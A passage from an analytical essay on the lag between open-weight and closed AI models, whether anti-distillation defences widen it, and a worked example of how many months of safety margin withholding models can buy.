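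There is little sign so far that the lag of open-weight models is growing. scaling01 calculated that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June to about 1.5 months for Kimi K3 in July. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's lag of 4.4–5.3 months is shorter than the six months Epoch found before June under its stricter rule, which is the fairer comparison. In cybersecurity, the lag was 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, but different organisations measured the two with different tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the two months before late August a "breakout period" for open models.

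These models came out too early to be a good test. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after Fable 5, so Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the filter existed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, two months before Anthropic reported success against distillation. Any effects of the autumn defences should show in models released in 2027. As of late November, the latest overall estimate on Epoch's list of its work on open models was from May.

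Even then, the lag could change for other reasons. It could shrink if closed developers delay releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or if Chinese companies get more chips. Semafor reports that the Trump administration has eased restrictions on the sale of some chips. The lag could grow if a closed developer makes a sudden advance, or if companies stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B, for example, but Epoch lists its newer Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

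A small effect would be impossible to see. In the earlier example, Fable's filter delayed a rival by 12 days over more than two years, but Epoch's estimate had already risen by a month when Anthropic introduced the filter.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how far open models lag on different skills. If the filter works, open models should fall further behind at building pretraining software than at ordinary coding, which the filter leaves alone. If hiding reasoning works, they should fall behind most on problems where the final answer reveals little about how to reach it. Either comparison would remove much of the effect of chips and release dates, since these affect all skills. It could still mislead if developers concentrate on one skill for reasons unrelated to the restriction.

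### What a few months are worth

In the original example, a careless rival with access to the cautious developer's models arrives at month 20, and the safety work ends at month 24. Without any AI help, the rival would arrive at month 30.

Now suppose the developer withholds every new model, but an open model always matches it four months later. In any month, the rival has the help that a paying customer had four months earlier. It therefore makes the same progress as a paying customer, at most four months late, and arrives by month 24. This is the most that the restriction can gain for different lags:

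| Lag of open models | Latest arrival of the rival | Best possible safety margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 20 | −4 |
| 4 months | Month 24 | 0 |
| 6 months | Month 26 | +2 |
| 8 months | Month 28 | +4 |
| Open models never catch up | Month 30 | +6 |

In this example, the safety work finishes just in time with Epoch's four-month lag and with four months to spare with CAISI's eight-month lag. The table uses a constant lag. If the restriction also slows the open developers, the lag grows and the rival may arrive later.

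Withholding only one model gains much less time. If the rival goes without help for four months and then downloads an equally good open model, it does the remaining 26 months of work in 17.3 months and arrives at month 21.3. The restriction gains about 40 days. It gains only about eight days against a rival with a good model of its own, which would arrive at month 30 without access and month 28 with it.

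A four-month gain is still useful to a developer whose safety researchers work twice as fast with AI. In that time they can do what would take eight months without AI, or a sixth of the work in the example. The gain is much less useful if AI can't shorten the remaining work.

UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to fix weaknesses using closed models before open models make the same skills available to everyone. This requires developers to give defenders access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and defenders to act quickly. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

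Open-weight developers can add to this time by delaying the release of their weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is longer than the eight days a cautious developer gains in the example by withholding one model from a well-equipped rival.
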